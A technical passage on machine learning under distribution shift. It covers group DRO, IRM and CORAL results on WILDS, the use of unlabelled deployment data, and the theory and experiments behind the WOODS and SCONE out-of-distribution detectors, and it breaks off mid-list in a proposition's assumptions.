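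Reweighting can also fail with large neural networks, which can fit every training example perfectly. The loss on each example is then zero, whatever its weight. Koh and colleagues note that reweighting works only while the training loss has not vanished, so they stopped training early. On camera-trap images, they tried a simpler form of reweighting that gives every species equal total weight. Its macro F1 at unfamiliar sites was 26.2, compared with 31.0 for ordinary training.

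### Training for the worst group

Importance weights need an estimate of deployment conditions. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead prepares for the worst mixture of conditions that developers have already seen. They divide the training data into groups, such as sun and snow, and solve

min over θ of max over groups g of L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the network's parameters and L_g for the average loss on group g. Training alternates between two steps. It raises the weights of the groups with the highest current loss, and then it updates the network on the weighted loss. In the vehicle example, with error as the loss, A's worst group has an error of 30% and B's has 10%, so group DRO prefers B however much snow there is in deployment.

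Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this objective alone fails in very large networks. When the average training loss is near zero, so is the loss on every group, which leaves the objective almost nothing to reduce. The network does poorly on some groups only when it is tested on new examples. Stronger regularisation, through a larger penalty on the network's weights or stopping training early, prevented this near-perfect fit. Combining it with the objective raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

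In WILDS, group DRO helped most when the test groups were the same as the training groups. On a dataset of online comments, where the task is to recognise toxic ones, it raised the lowest accuracy for any demographic group from 56.0% to 70.0%. This gain looks smaller because Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, later reached 66.6% with ordinary training after balancing the toxic and non-toxic comments.

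Group DRO did worse than ordinary training at new sites, scoring 23.9 on camera traps and 68.4% on the unseen hospital. Its guarantee covers only mixtures of the training groups, and the unseen hospital, which had unusual stains, is not a mixture of the three training hospitals.

### Features that work everywhere

Invariance methods are designed for new environments. They assume that some features predict the class in the same way everywhere, while others, such as the background, predict it only in some environments. If training can find the stable features by comparing environments, the classifier should also work in a new one.

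CORAL, which Sun and Saenko published in 2016, penalises differences between environments in the means and covariances of the network's features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), by Arjovsky and colleagues in 2019, also takes the labels into account. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives the definition: a representation Φ elicits an invariant predictor if one classifier w on top of it achieves the minimum loss in every environment at once. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) writes the training problem as

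minimise Σₑ Lₑ(w∘Φ), where w must minimise Lₑ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every environment e

This problem contains a separate minimisation for each environment, which makes it hard to solve. The practical version, set out in *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022), replaces the condition with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(h) + α · (dRₑ(t·h)/dt at t = 1)² ]

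Here h is the whole predictor, Rₑ is its loss in environment e, and t is a number that multiplies its class scores. If scaling all the scores slightly up or down would lower the loss in an environment, the predictor is not optimal there, and the penalty is positive.

Suppose a classifier has to tell foxes from turkeys and can use either the animal's outline or the background. The outline is right for 80% of the pictures at each of two camera traps, while the background is right for 90% at one and 70% at the other. Ordinary training doesn't favour the outline, because either feature leads to a confidence of 80% and the same average loss (0.50).

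The penalty is larger for the background than for the outline. A confidence of 80% corresponds to a score of log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, and the derivative at each trap is 1.39 × (0.8 − share of right answers). For the background, the derivative is −0.14 at one trap and +0.14 at the other, which gives a penalty of about 0.04 before multiplying by α. For the outline, both derivatives are zero. At a third trap where the background is right for only 30% of the pictures, a classifier that relies on the outline is right for 80% of them, and one that relies on the background is right for 30%.

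The penalty can also be almost zero for a predictor that is not invariant. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs one that agrees with the ideal invariant predictor on nearly all training inputs and with an ordinarily trained predictor on the rest, which are too few to affect the penalty much. But if the features of a new environment lie far enough from those of the training environments, the constructed predictor behaves like the ordinarily trained one on almost all of the new inputs, so the penalty offers the least protection against the largest shifts.

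The WILDS results for unfamiliar sites agree with this pessimism:

| Method | Camera traps, macro F1 | Pathology slides, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31.0 | 70.3% |
| CORAL | 32.8 | 59.5% |
| IRM | 15.1 | 64.2% |
| Group DRO | 23.9 | 68.4% |

On the hospital task, tuning selected the smallest available penalty for both CORAL and IRM, and they still did worse than ordinary training. Koh and colleagues suspect that IRM did so poorly on camera traps because many traps have few pictures, which can bias the usual estimate of the penalty. The figure of 15.1 may therefore be due more to a poor estimator than to a flaw in the idea behind IRM.

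### Against well-tuned ordinary training

Many earlier papers had reported gains from such methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, suspected that the gains came partly from differences in networks, data and tuning. They compared ordinary training with eight alternatives on seven image datasets under identical conditions, leaving one environment out of the training data for each test. They tried 20 random settings for every method and test environment and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

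With settings chosen on held-out data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for CORAL, 65.5% for group DRO and 66.0% for IRM. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average under any of the three ways of choosing settings. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four datasets. On pictures of household objects in different styles, for example, it scored 67.5% against 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, and acknowledge that some rival methods might also improve with the same changes.

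IRM had a clear advantage on one dataset, Coloured MNIST, which the averages hide, but only under unrealistic conditions. In this dataset, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label during training but is misleading in the test. When the researchers chose the settings using labelled data from the test environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. When they had only the training environments to choose with, they could not identify the settings that worked, and IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%.

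Choosing settings is just as uncertain in WILDS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got better results by tuning on familiar environments than by holding out one training environment. Koh and colleagues found that tuning on a separate unfamiliar environment worked as well or better, possibly because WILDS has many more environments. But *Improving Baselines in the Wild* reports only a weak correlation between tuning scores and test scores on the camera traps. It also reports that minor changes in settings considerably improved the baseline, mainly on a WILDS dataset of satellite images. Small published gains over a fixed baseline may therefore come from tuning.

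### Unlabelled data from the new sites

CORAL was originally a method for using unlabelled data from the place of deployment, but the 2020 WILDS comparison did not supply any. Sagawa and colleagues extended WILDS in 2021, adding 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets. The hospital dataset gained about 600,000 patches from the test hospital. The camera-trap dataset gained 819,120 pictures from 3,215 additional traps, but none from the test traps.

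The researchers compared several ways of using such data. CORAL and DANN make the features of labelled and unlabelled inputs resemble each other. DANN does this by training an auxiliary classifier to tell the two sources apart and changing the features until that classifier fails. Pseudo-labelling treats the network's own predictions on unlabelled inputs as correct labels. FixMatch and Noisy Student add augmentation to this. FixMatch updates the labels at every training step, whereas Noisy Student fully trains a teacher network and then trains a student on the teacher's labels. SwAV learns features from the unlabelled images, and the classifier is then trained on the labelled data.

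| Method | Camera traps, macro F1 | Pathology slides, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no augmentation | 30.6 | 70.8% |
| Ordinary training | 32.2 | 82.0% |
| CORAL | 27.9 | 77.9% |
| DANN | 31.9 | 68.4% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 30.3 | 67.7% |
| FixMatch | 31.0 | 71.0% |
| Noisy Student | 32.1 | 86.7% |
| SwAV | 29.0 | 91.4% |

No method that used the additional camera-trap pictures beat ordinary training. On the pathology slides, SwAV and Noisy Student clearly helped, while the other four methods lowered accuracy. Augmentation had already added 11 points there without any unlabelled data, because its random colour changes imitate different stains. The only other clear gain was on satellite images, where Noisy Student raised accuracy in the worst region from 34.8% to 37.8%. On text, molecules, wheat fields and poverty maps, unlabelled data brought no clear gain and often made results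 worse.

The additional camera-trap pictures contained useful information that the methods could not extract without labels. When Sagawa and colleagues trained on these pictures with their true labels, macro F1 at unfamiliar sites rose to 44.0. Faulty implementation probably doesn't explain the methods' failure, because all of them except CORAL beat ordinary training on a standard test of adapting from photographs to sketches.

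Sagawa and colleagues suspect that labelling too early hurts FixMatch's performance. Early in training, a network produces many wrong labels, and training on them reinforces its mistakes. Noisy Student's teacher finishes training on the labelled data before it labels anything, although it too can be wrong at an unfamiliar site.

### Every input gets a known class

All these methods assume that each input belongs to one of the classes in the training data. This holds for the camera-trap data in WILDS because Koh and colleagues removed every test picture of a species that was absent from the training set. An ecologist who installs a new trap cannot do the same. The "empty" class does not cover unknown species, because it is for pictures without an animal.

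Importance weighting, group DRO and IRM help the classifier choose among known classes but give it no way to decline to answer. Exact importance weights would still work if some of the unlabelled pictures showed deer. If a fifth of the deployment pictures show deer, the weights for sunny and snowy vehicles all shrink by a fifth, which leaves the best classifier unchanged. Pseudo-labelling is more vulnerable because it labels each deer as some vehicle and then trains the network to predict that label.

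Matching features can do similar damage. Suppose one feature averages 0 for vehicles in both the labelled and the unlabelled pictures, and 10 for deer. If deer make up a fifth of the unlabelled pictures, the unlabelled average is 2, and CORAL penalises the difference. Training can remove this difference by moving the deer to 0, but then a detector can't use the feature to reject them.

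## Training a detector on unlabelled deployment data, from 2010 to 2022

Pictures of an unfamiliar class, such as deer, in an unlabelled deployment sample cause trouble for methods that assign every input to a known class. A detector can learn from these pictures if its training method does not need them to be labelled as unfamiliar. Statisticians had worked out how to do this by 2010. In 2022, Julian Katz-Samuels and colleagues built on their result with WOODS ("wild OOD detection sans supervision"), which trains one neural network both to classify inputs and to reject unknown ones.

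### A mixture of known and unknown inputs

Let P_in be the distribution of the labelled training inputs, P_out the distribution of the unknown inputs, and π the mixture share. The model of wild data is

P_wild = (1 − π) · P_in + π · P_out

Each wild input is an ordinary ID input with probability 1 − π and an unknown one with probability π. Statisticians call this a contamination model and trace it to a 1964 paper by Huber. Later papers on wild data, including *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) and *Medix* (2025), still use it. The operators have a labelled sample from P_in and an unlabelled one from P_wild, but they don't know π or P_out.

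Blanchard, Lee and Scott worked out what a detector can learn from these two samples in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2010), which extends a preliminary version, *Novelty detection* (Scott and Blanchard, 2009). The standard approach at the time used only the known inputs, estimating how densely they fill the input space and rejecting anything in a sparse region. Blanchard and colleagues point out that this rule is optimal if unknown inputs are spread evenly over the region where known ones occur, but can otherwise do arbitrarily badly. A detector can't recognise a single unknown input in a dense region, because it looks familiar. But if there are many, the wild sample is denser there than the known inputs alone would make it, and comparing the two samples reveals them.

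To see how the comparison works, let F be a detector's false alarm rate and M the share of unknown inputs that it wrongly accepts. The share of wild inputs that it accepts is

A = (1 − π)(1 − F) + πM

The operators can measure A by running the detector on the wild sample, and F by running it on ID inputs held back from training. They cannot measure M, because they do not know which wild inputs are unknown. But if two detectors have the same false alarm rate, the term (1 − π)(1 − F) is the same for both, so the one that accepts fewer wild inputs must accept fewer unknown ones.

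Suppose π = 0.1 and both detectors have a false alarm rate of α = 0.05, so that M is their FPR95. Then

A = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1M = 0.855 + 0.1M

A detector that misses half of the unknown inputs accepts 90.5% of the wild sample, and one that misses a tenth of them accepts 86.5%. The operators can use these percentages to pick the better detector without knowing π or labelling any deer.

Developers usually require a false alarm rate of at most α, which complicates the comparison. Suppose one detector has F = 5% and M = 30%, and a second has F = 1% and M = 10%. The second is better on both counts, but it accepts 90.1% of the wild inputs, compared with 88.5% for the first, because it also accepts more of the known ones. The rule therefore picks the worse detector. Blanchard and colleagues rule this out by assuming that, for every α, one of the candidate detectors has a false alarm rate of exactly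 α and the lowest miss rate possible within that limit. Detectors that threshold a continuous score usually satisfy the assumption. In the example, the developers can tighten the better detector's threshold until it rejects 5% of ID inputs. This can't raise its miss rate, so it now accepts at most 86.5% of the wild inputs, and the rule picks it. Under this assumption, they prove that the detector that accepts the smallest share of wild data also has the lowest miss rate.

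The same conclusion follows from probability densities. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best detector at any false alarm rate rejects the inputs for which p_out(x)/p_in(x) is largest. Dividing the mixture formula by p_in gives

p_wild(x) / p_in(x) = (1 − π) + π · p_out(x) / p_in(x)

With π = 0.1, an input 20 times as common among unknown inputs as among known ones has a wild ratio of 2.9, one equally common in both has a ratio of 1, and one that never occurs among unknown inputs has a ratio of 0.9. Mixing shrinks these differences but keeps the order, so a classifier that learns to tell wild inputs from labelled ones also learns which inputs to reject. Importance weighting uses the same ratio to give high-ratio inputs more weight, whereas the detector should reject them.

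### Rare unknown inputs and sampling error

Real samples are finite, so the operators know A and F only approximately. Solving the formula for the miss rate gives

M = [A − (1 − π)(1 − F)] / π

Dividing by π magnifies any error in A. Suppose the detector misses 10% of unknown inputs, the wild sample contains 10,000 inputs, and the false alarm rate is exactly 5%:

| | π = 0.1 | π = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
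| Accepted share of wild data | 0.855 + 0.1M | 0.9405 + 0.01M |
| Accepted share if M = 10% | 86.5% | 94.15% |
| Accepted share if M = 50% | 90.5% | 94.55% |
| Difference, in wild inputs | 400 | 40 |
| Standard error of M | 3.4 points | 23.5 points |

At π = 0.01, a good detector and a poor one differ by only 40 accepted inputs in 10,000. To reduce the standard error to 3.4 points again, the operators would need about 470,000 wild inputs. Any error in the false alarm rate F is also multiplied by (1 − π)/π when the miss rate is calculated. This factor is 9 at π = 0.1 and 99 at π = 0.01. If the operators estimate F from 10,000 ID inputs, its standard error is only 0.22 points, but this adds an error of about 2 points to the miss rate at π = 0.1 and about 22 points at π = 0.01.

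The general bound has the same form. For a set of detectors of limited flexibility, Blanchard and colleagues prove that the excess miss rate is at most a constant times the sum of two sampling errors, one for each sample, divided by π. Each error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of its sample's size. The bound holds for any distribution of unknown inputs, whereas methods that use only known inputs must assume one.

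Blanchard and colleagues tested the approach on 18 small datasets, using one class as the known inputs and another as the unknown ones. They compared a density estimate based on known inputs alone with the ratio of two such estimates, one for wild and one for known inputs. They also ranked these two and three hybrid methods from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on each dataset. In the table, each cell gives the result without wild data and then with it:

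| π | AUROC, "banana" (2 features) | AUROC, "splice" (60 features) | Average rank, 18 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.924 / 0.939 | 0.415 / 0.935 | 4.28 / 1.94 |
| 0.2 | 0.924 / 0.915 | 0.415 / 0.702 | 3.28 / 3.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.924 / 0.891 | 0.415 / 0.630 | 2.83 / 4.00 |
| 0 | 0.924 / 0.540 | 0.415 / 0.523 | 1.89 / 4.39 |

Wild data helped most on datasets with many features, where unknown inputs apparently did not lie in the sparse regions that the older approach rejects. On average, using wild data was clearly better at π = 0.5 and clearly worse at π = 0, where the wild sample contains no unknown inputs and the comparison can only detect noise. It also ranked lower at π = 0.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The samples were small, and some contained fewer than ten unknown inputs.

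The hybrid methods add artificial inputs, spread evenly over the input space, to the wild sample. The artificial inputs make the method behave like the older density rule when the sample has no unknown inputs. If the sample has many unknown inputs, these outnumber the artificial ones and determine the result. At π = 0.1 and π = 0.2, a hybrid with half as many artificial inputs as wild ones had the best average rank.

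Any detector also gives a lower bound on π. Because M cannot be negative, π ≥ 1 − A/(1 − F). If a detector accepts 86.5% of wild inputs and 95% of ID inputs, at least 8.9% of the wild data is unknown, ignoring sampling error. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful upper bound exists without further assumptions, because unknown inputs can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from known ones. Without such assumptions, operators cannot show that a wild sample contains no unknown inputs.

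### The WOODS objective

*Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* carries this approach over to neural networks that also have to classify. The developers choose the network's parameters θ to

- minimise the share of wild inputs that the detector accepts,
- while rejecting at most a share α of the labelled inputs,
- and keeping the classification error at or below a limit τ.

When π = 0.1, about nine in ten wild inputs are known, and the objective pushes the network to reject those too. The limit α on false alarms prevents this. The network cannot distinguish a car in the wild sample from a car in the labelled data, so rejecting one would mean rejecting the other. Once false alarms reach α, the network can lower the accepted share further only by rejecting inputs that the labelled data lack. The limit τ, which was not in the 2010 work, is necessary because the detector and the classifier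 share their parameters, and training for detection alone could damage classification.

The detector uses the energy score and rejects any input above zero. Fixing the threshold in advance barely limits the detector, because the network can shift all its class scores together without changing the classification loss. For example, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network gave an ID image an energy of −11.19 and a house number an energy of −7.11, so a threshold at zero accepts both. Subtracting 9 from every class score changes the energies to −2.19 and +1.89, so the same threshold rejects only the house number.

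An input is either accepted or rejected, so small changes to the parameters usually leave the count unchanged and give gradient descent nothing to follow. WOODS therefore replaces the count with a smooth function, the sigmoid. Let

a(x) = 1 / [1 + exp(k · E(x))], with k > 0

This soft acceptance is close to 1 for very negative energy, 0.5 at the threshold and close to 0 for very positive energy. The network learns the slope k during training. The problem becomes

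minimise the average of a(x̃) over wild inputs

subject to: average of [1 − a(x)] over labelled inputs ≤ α

and: average of [−log p_y(x)] over labelled inputs ≤ τ

*Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* writes the slope as w and the soft acceptance as 1/[1 + exp(−w · E(x))]. This matches the stated problem only if w is negative, so that k = −w. With a positive w, the same formulas would give labelled inputs positive energy and push wild inputs towards negative energy. The authors' slides describe the score in this formula as higher for ID samples, as negative energy is, so the mismatch is probably a sign error in E.

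The proof relies on the sigmoid's soft acceptance and soft rejection always adding up to one. The formula A = (1 − π)(1 − F) + πM therefore still holds when all three rates are soft, so minimising the soft acceptance of wild inputs at a fixed soft false alarm rate also minimises the soft miss rate.

The sigmoid also limits the influence of any single input. The size of its gradient with respect to the energy is k · a · (1 − a), which never exceeds k/4. With k = 1, a stray car with an energy of −23 has a gradient of about 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 3.6 in energy fine-tuning. But unknown inputs that the network scores as very familiar also have little influence. At its original energy of −7.11, the house number has a gradient of 0.0008 for k = 1 and 0.022 for k = 0.1, so the slope k affects how much the network can learn from such an image.

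### Enforcing the limits during training

Outlier Exposure (OE) and energy fine-tuning use a fixed weight for their detection loss, whereas WOODS adjusts its weights during training until the network meets both limits. It does this with the augmented Lagrangian method, a constrained optimisation technique from 1969.

Let u be the amount by which the network exceeds a limit, so that a negative u means there is room to spare. For the false alarm limit, u is the average soft rejection of labelled inputs minus α. Each limit contributes a penalty to the loss:

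ψ(u, λ) = λu + (β/2)u² if λ + βu ≥ 0, and −λ²/(2β) otherwise

The number λ is called the multiplier, and β controls how sharply the penalty grows. Where the upper formula applies, the slope of ψ with respect to u is λ + βu, which is the limit's current weight in training. Elsewhere the penalty is flat, so the limit has no effect on training.

Training repeats the following steps:

1. For one pass through the data, update the network by gradient descent on the average soft acceptance of wild inputs plus the two penalties, keeping λ and β fixed.
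2. At the end of the pass, change each multiplier by μ times the slope of its penalty with respect to λ. This slope is u wherever the upper formula applies.
3. If the network exceeds a limit by more than a tolerance of 0.05, multiply that limit's β by 1.1 or 1.5, depending on the chosen setting.

(The printed algorithm takes the gradient for the multiplier with respect to θ; the paper's general description of the method correctly uses λ.)

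Suppose α = 0.05, λ = 0.5, β = 1 and μ = 1, and the network's average soft rejection of labelled inputs is 12%. Then u = 0.07, and the limit has a weight of 0.57. After the pass, λ rises to 0.57, and β rises from 1 to 1.5 because the excess is above the tolerance. If soft rejection stays at 12%, the weight in the next pass is 0.57 + 1.5 × 0.07 ≈ 0.68. If it falls to 2%, u is −0.03 and the weight drops to about 0.53, which leaves the network freer to reject wild inputs.

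This procedure differs from the textbook method in two ways. First, the textbook method assumes convex functions, for which every local minimum is also a global minimum, but a neural network's loss is not convex. Second, WOODS computes each penalty on a small batch instead of the whole dataset. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a batch of 128 labelled images contains about six false alarms, so u varies considerably between batches. Because the penalty is convex in u, its average over batches is at least as large as the penalty for the whole dataset, so training minimises an upper bound on the intended loss.

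Katz-Samuels and colleagues report that training reduced the excess over the false alarm limit, α, to zero, within a tolerance of 0.05. Since α was also 0.05, that tolerance would allow an average soft rejection of up to 10%. The benchmark results do not show how well the threshold at zero controls false alarms, because FPR95 is calculated at a separately chosen threshold. Operators who use the threshold at zero would have to check its false alarm rate on held-out ID inputs.

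### The guarantee

Proposition 3.1 in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* extends the 2010 bound to the sigmoid loss and adds classification. It covers a problem with two classes. Let n be the number of labelled inputs, m the number of wild inputs, and "opt" the lowest soft miss rate that any network of the given design can achieve within both limits. With probability at least 1 − δ, the network that solves the training problem satisfies

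- soft miss rate ≤ opt + c₁(εₙ + εₘ)/π
- soft false alarm rate ≤ α + c₂εₙ
- classification loss ≤ τ + c₃εₙ

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants. Only the bound on misses contains 1/π, because the labelled sample measures the other two quantities directly. The proof again assumes that some network achieves the optimum with a false alarm rate of exactly α, and it now has to stay within τ as well.

Each ε is the sum of two terms. One is √(2 ln(6/δ)/k) for a sample of size k, which is about 0.02 for 95% confidence and 25,000 inputs. Even if c₁ were 1 and the other term were zero, the bound would allow an excess miss rate of 39 percentage points at π = 0.1. At π = 0.01 it would allow more than 100 points, and so would not limit the miss rate at all.

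The other term is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well networks of the given design can fit random labels. Large networks can fit random labels almost perfectly, so this term may not shrink as the samples grow. Katz-Samuels and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that penalising large weights and starting from a pretrained network with a low learning rate keep the complexity down in practice. They conjecture that the requirement to classify well does too. These arguments are reasonable, but they do not give a number to put into the bound. The proposition also assumes that training finds the solution of the constrained problem, and its bound on misses applies only to unknown inputs from the same source as those in the wild data. It explains why the objective is sensible, but experiments are needed to show that WOODS works.

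### When the unknown inputs stay the same

Katz-Samuels and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the known data, with 25,000 images as labelled training data and the other 25,000 as the ID part of the wild data. The unknown images came from collections of house numbers (SVHN), textures and places, and from cropped and resized versions of LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. Each training batch combined 128 labelled images with 128 wild ones. At π = 0.1, about 13 of the wild images were unknown on average.

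In the stationary setting, the unknown images in the wild data and in the test come from the same collection. For the house-number test, for example, the wild data mixed CIFAR-100 with house numbers, and the researchers tested on other house numbers. They trained a separate network for each collection and averaged the results:

| Method | Uses wild data | FPR95 | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
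| Maximum softmax probability | no | 79.94% | 75.96% |
| Energy score | no | 72.12% | 75.96% |
| Mahalanobis | no | 59.63% | 75.96% |
| Energy fine-tuning | yes | 19.72% | 73.46% |
| Outlier Exposure | yes | 18.89% | 71.65% |
| WOODS | yes | 11.53% | 74.79% |

WOODS improved on Mahalanobis, the best method without wild data, by 48.1 percentage points. OE gained 40.7 of those points by treating the same contaminated sample as if it contained only outliers. Most of the improvement therefore came from seeing examples of the unknown inputs, and the WOODS objective contributed the remaining 7.4 points. OE achieved this even though 90% of its supposed outliers belonged to known classes. Its training is similar to learning to tell wild inputs from labelled ones, which the density ratio shows is enough to rank inputs correctly.

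Training for detection reduced accuracy by 4.3 points with OE but only 1.2 with WOODS. The limit τ may not be the only reason for the smaller drop, because it was loose, at twice the pretrained network's loss.

WOODS improved on OE most on places, where its FPR95 was 37.9%, compared with 60.2% for OE. On house numbers and both versions of LSUN, OE's FPR95 was already below 4%. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, FPR95 averaged 3.8% for WOODS and 7.4% for OE. The best method without wild data, the self-supervised method CSI, averaged 17.4%.

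Katz-Samuels and colleagues also tried a variant, WOODS-alt, which replaces the energy score with a small network that learns a detection score from the classifier's features. It did even better than WOODS on CIFAR-100, with an FPR95 of 7.8% and an accuracy of 75.2%. They expected it to do worse than WOODS on new kinds of unknown input, because the energy score works to some extent without training on outliers, while an untrained detection network does no better than chance. They say some experiments confirmed this, but give no figures.

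### When the unknown inputs change

In the non-stationary setting, the unknown inputs in the test come from a different source. Katz-Samuels and colleagues mixed CIFAR-100 with 300,000 random web images, again at π = 0.1, and tested the resulting detectors on the same five collections. The table gives FPR95 for both settings, with the two methods that use no wild data for comparison:

| Unknown test images | Energy score | Mahalanobis | WOODS, same source | WOODS, different source |
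|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 85.8% | 57.5% | 0.52% | 71.67% |
| LSUN, resized | 79.5% | 21.2% | 0.4% | 59.3% |
| LSUN, cropped | 35.3% | 91.2% | 0.9% | 15.0% |
| Textures | 79.4% | 39.4% | 17.9% | 61.4% |
| Places | 80.6% | 88.8% | 37.9% | 64.2% |
| Average | 72.1% | 59.6% | 11.5% | 54.3% |

The 54.3% average is the mean of five results from Katz-Samuels and colleagues, who did not report it themselves. WOODS's lead over Mahalanobis shrinks from 48.1 points to 5.3, and Mahalanobis is better on three of the five collections. A WOODS detector trained on house numbers missed about one in 200 of them, while one trained on web images missed more than two thirds.

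Wild data still helped when it came from another source. Compared with the energy score of an ordinary network, WOODS lowered FPR95 on every collection, by 17.8 points on average. Its average FPR95 was also lower than those of energy fine-tuning (62.7%) and OE (73.6%) on the same data. OE did worse than Mahalanobis here, although it had been 40.7 points better in the stationary setting.

WOODS kept much more of its advantage on CIFAR-10, where its average FPR95 rose from 3.8% to 9.6% when the source changed but stayed well below CSI's 17.4%. How much a change of source hurts detection therefore depends heavily on how hard the known classes are to separate from everything else. Training also lasted 50 passes in the non-stationary setting and 100 in the other, which may explain a small part of the difference.

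Detection can be poor even when the unfamiliar inputs in training and testing come from the same source. Katz-Samuels and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-100 detectors on held-out images from the web collection used in training. At π = 0.1, WOODS had an FPR95 of 55.5%, far above the stationary average of 11.5%. House numbers resemble one another, so a detector can learn to recognise them from a few examples, whereas random web images show almost anything. A real deployment could resemble either case. A roadside camera may record the same few animals every week, while users of a photo app can upload whatever they like.

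### The mixture share and the choice of settings

The same web-image test shows how performance depends on π. These are the FPR95 figures with CIFAR-100 as the known data:

| π | Outlier Exposure | Energy fine-tuning | WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75.3% | 66.9% | 62.5% |
| 0.1 | 72.2% | 64.2% | 55.5% |
| 0.2 | 65.4% | 56.1% | 49.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.7% | 48.1% | 45.0% |
| 1.0 | 44.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |

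All three methods got worse as unknown inputs became rarer, as the 1/π bound suggests. WOODS had its clearest advantages between π = 0.05 and π = 0.2. It had none at π = 1, where the wild sample contains only unknown images. The difference at π = 1 is within the standard error of 3 points, but on house numbers OE was clearly better, at 46.5% against 62.1% for WOODS. This fits the explanation that WOODS does better because it copes with known inputs in the outlier sample. Developers who already have a clean outlier set have little reason to use it. The experiments stop at π = 0.05, so they do not cover a deployment in which one input in a hundred is unknown.

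Shah, who later applied WOODS to plant images, considers its use of unlabelled data the most realistic assumption of any method in that comparison. The tuning in the original experiments was less realistic. Katz-Samuels and colleagues chose settings such as the multiplier's step size using validation data that included images known to be OOD, from the same source as the unknown images in the wild data. An operator with only a wild sample has no such images. The researchers tuned OE and energy fine-tuning in the same way, so WOODS was not the only method to benefit, but all three might do worse without those images.

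The appendix to *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* proposes a remedy that follows from the mixture formula. Developers hold back part of the wild sample, set each candidate's threshold to give the same false alarm rate, and keep the candidate that accepts the fewest held-back wild inputs. Katz-Samuels and colleagues show that the 2010 theory covers this procedure, but they do not report how well it chooses settings in practice. With 10,000 held-back inputs, the standard error of 3.4 points at π = 0.1 would be small enough for developers to rule out poor settings, but at π = 0.01 the choice could be close to random.

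The mixture model also has no separate component for the car in the snow. If the labelled pictures all show sunny weather, a snowy car does not come from P_in, so the model assigns it to P_out. Suppose a wild sample consists of 60% sunny vehicles, 30% snowy vehicles and 10% deer. Rejecting every deer lowers the accepted share by 10 points, but rejecting every snowy vehicle lowers it by 30. Neither limit prevents the detector from rejecting snowy vehicles, because both apply only to the labelled, sunny pictures. The CIFAR experiments could not reveal the problem, since the known images in the wild data came from the same dataset as the labelled ones. Bai and colleagues say the crucial difference from their own setting is that the WOODS mixture contains no covariate-shifted inputs.

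## Classifying shifted inputs while rejecting unknown ones, from 2023

The two-part mixture in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* has no place for the car in the snow. In 2023 Bai and colleagues gave such inputs a component of their own:

P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) · P_in + π_c · P_cov + π_s · P_sem

P_cov and P_sem are the distributions of covariate-shifted and semantically shifted inputs, and π_c and π_s are their shares of the wild data. The operators do not know these shares or which distribution any given wild input comes from. They want a detector that rejects only the semantically shifted inputs and a classifier that labels everything else correctly. Bai and colleagues proposed a method for this called SCONE (Semantic and Covariate Out-of-distribution LearNing via Energy Margins), which changes one constraint of WOODS.

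### How WOODS loses the snowy car

WOODS limits false alarms only on the labelled, sunny pictures, so training moves the detector's boundary as close to the sunny vehicles as that limit allows and leaves most of the snowy vehicles outside it.

This also damages classification. An input has high energy only if all its class scores are low, so raising the energy of a snowy car lowers its "car" score along with the rest. The scores end up close together, and small differences decide the label.

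Bai and colleagues used handwritten digits to demonstrate the problem. Their wild data contained 30% corrupted digits, 40% pictures of clothing and 30% ordinary digits. WOODS detected the clothing almost perfectly, with an FPR95 of 0.19%. It classified 97.88% of ordinary digits correctly, but only 88.10% of corrupted ones. SCONE raised accuracy on corrupted digits to 96.51%, with 97.79% accuracy on ordinary digits and an FPR95 of 0.02%.

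### The energy margin

SCONE keeps the detector's threshold at zero but requires labelled inputs to lie well below it. With a negative margin η, the problem is to

- minimise the share of wild inputs with energy at or below 0,
- while at most a share α of labelled inputs has energy at or above η,
- and the classification error stays at or below τ.

Setting η = 0 recovers WOODS. As in WOODS, training replaces the counts with sigmoids and enforces the limits with the augmented Lagrangian method.

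Suppose a classifier for cars and trucks gives a labelled sunny car a very low "truck" score. The sunny car's energy is then roughly minus its "car" score, so a "car" score of 2 is enough to satisfy WOODS. A snowy car in the wild sample has similar features, which limits how far training can move its scores from the sunny car's. If their "car" scores can differ by at most 6, WOODS can push the snowy car's "car" score down to −4. If its "truck" score is −3, the classifier calls it a truck, and its energy is about +2.7, so the detector rejects it.

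With η = −10, the sunny car must have a "car" score of about 10, so the snowy car's "car" score is at least 4. With the same "truck" score of −3, the snowy car's energy is now −4.0, so the detector accepts it, and the classifier labels it a car.

### The conditions behind Proposition 3.1

Bai and colleagues prove a version of this argument for two classes. Let f(x) be the score of one class minus the score of the other, and fix the two scores at f/2 and −f/2. The proposition assumes that

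- the features do not change during training, and every shifted input lies within a distance δ of an ID input of the same class in feature space,
- f is L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving a distance d in feature space changes f by at most L · d,
- α and τ are zero, so every ID input gets the right class and has energy below η.

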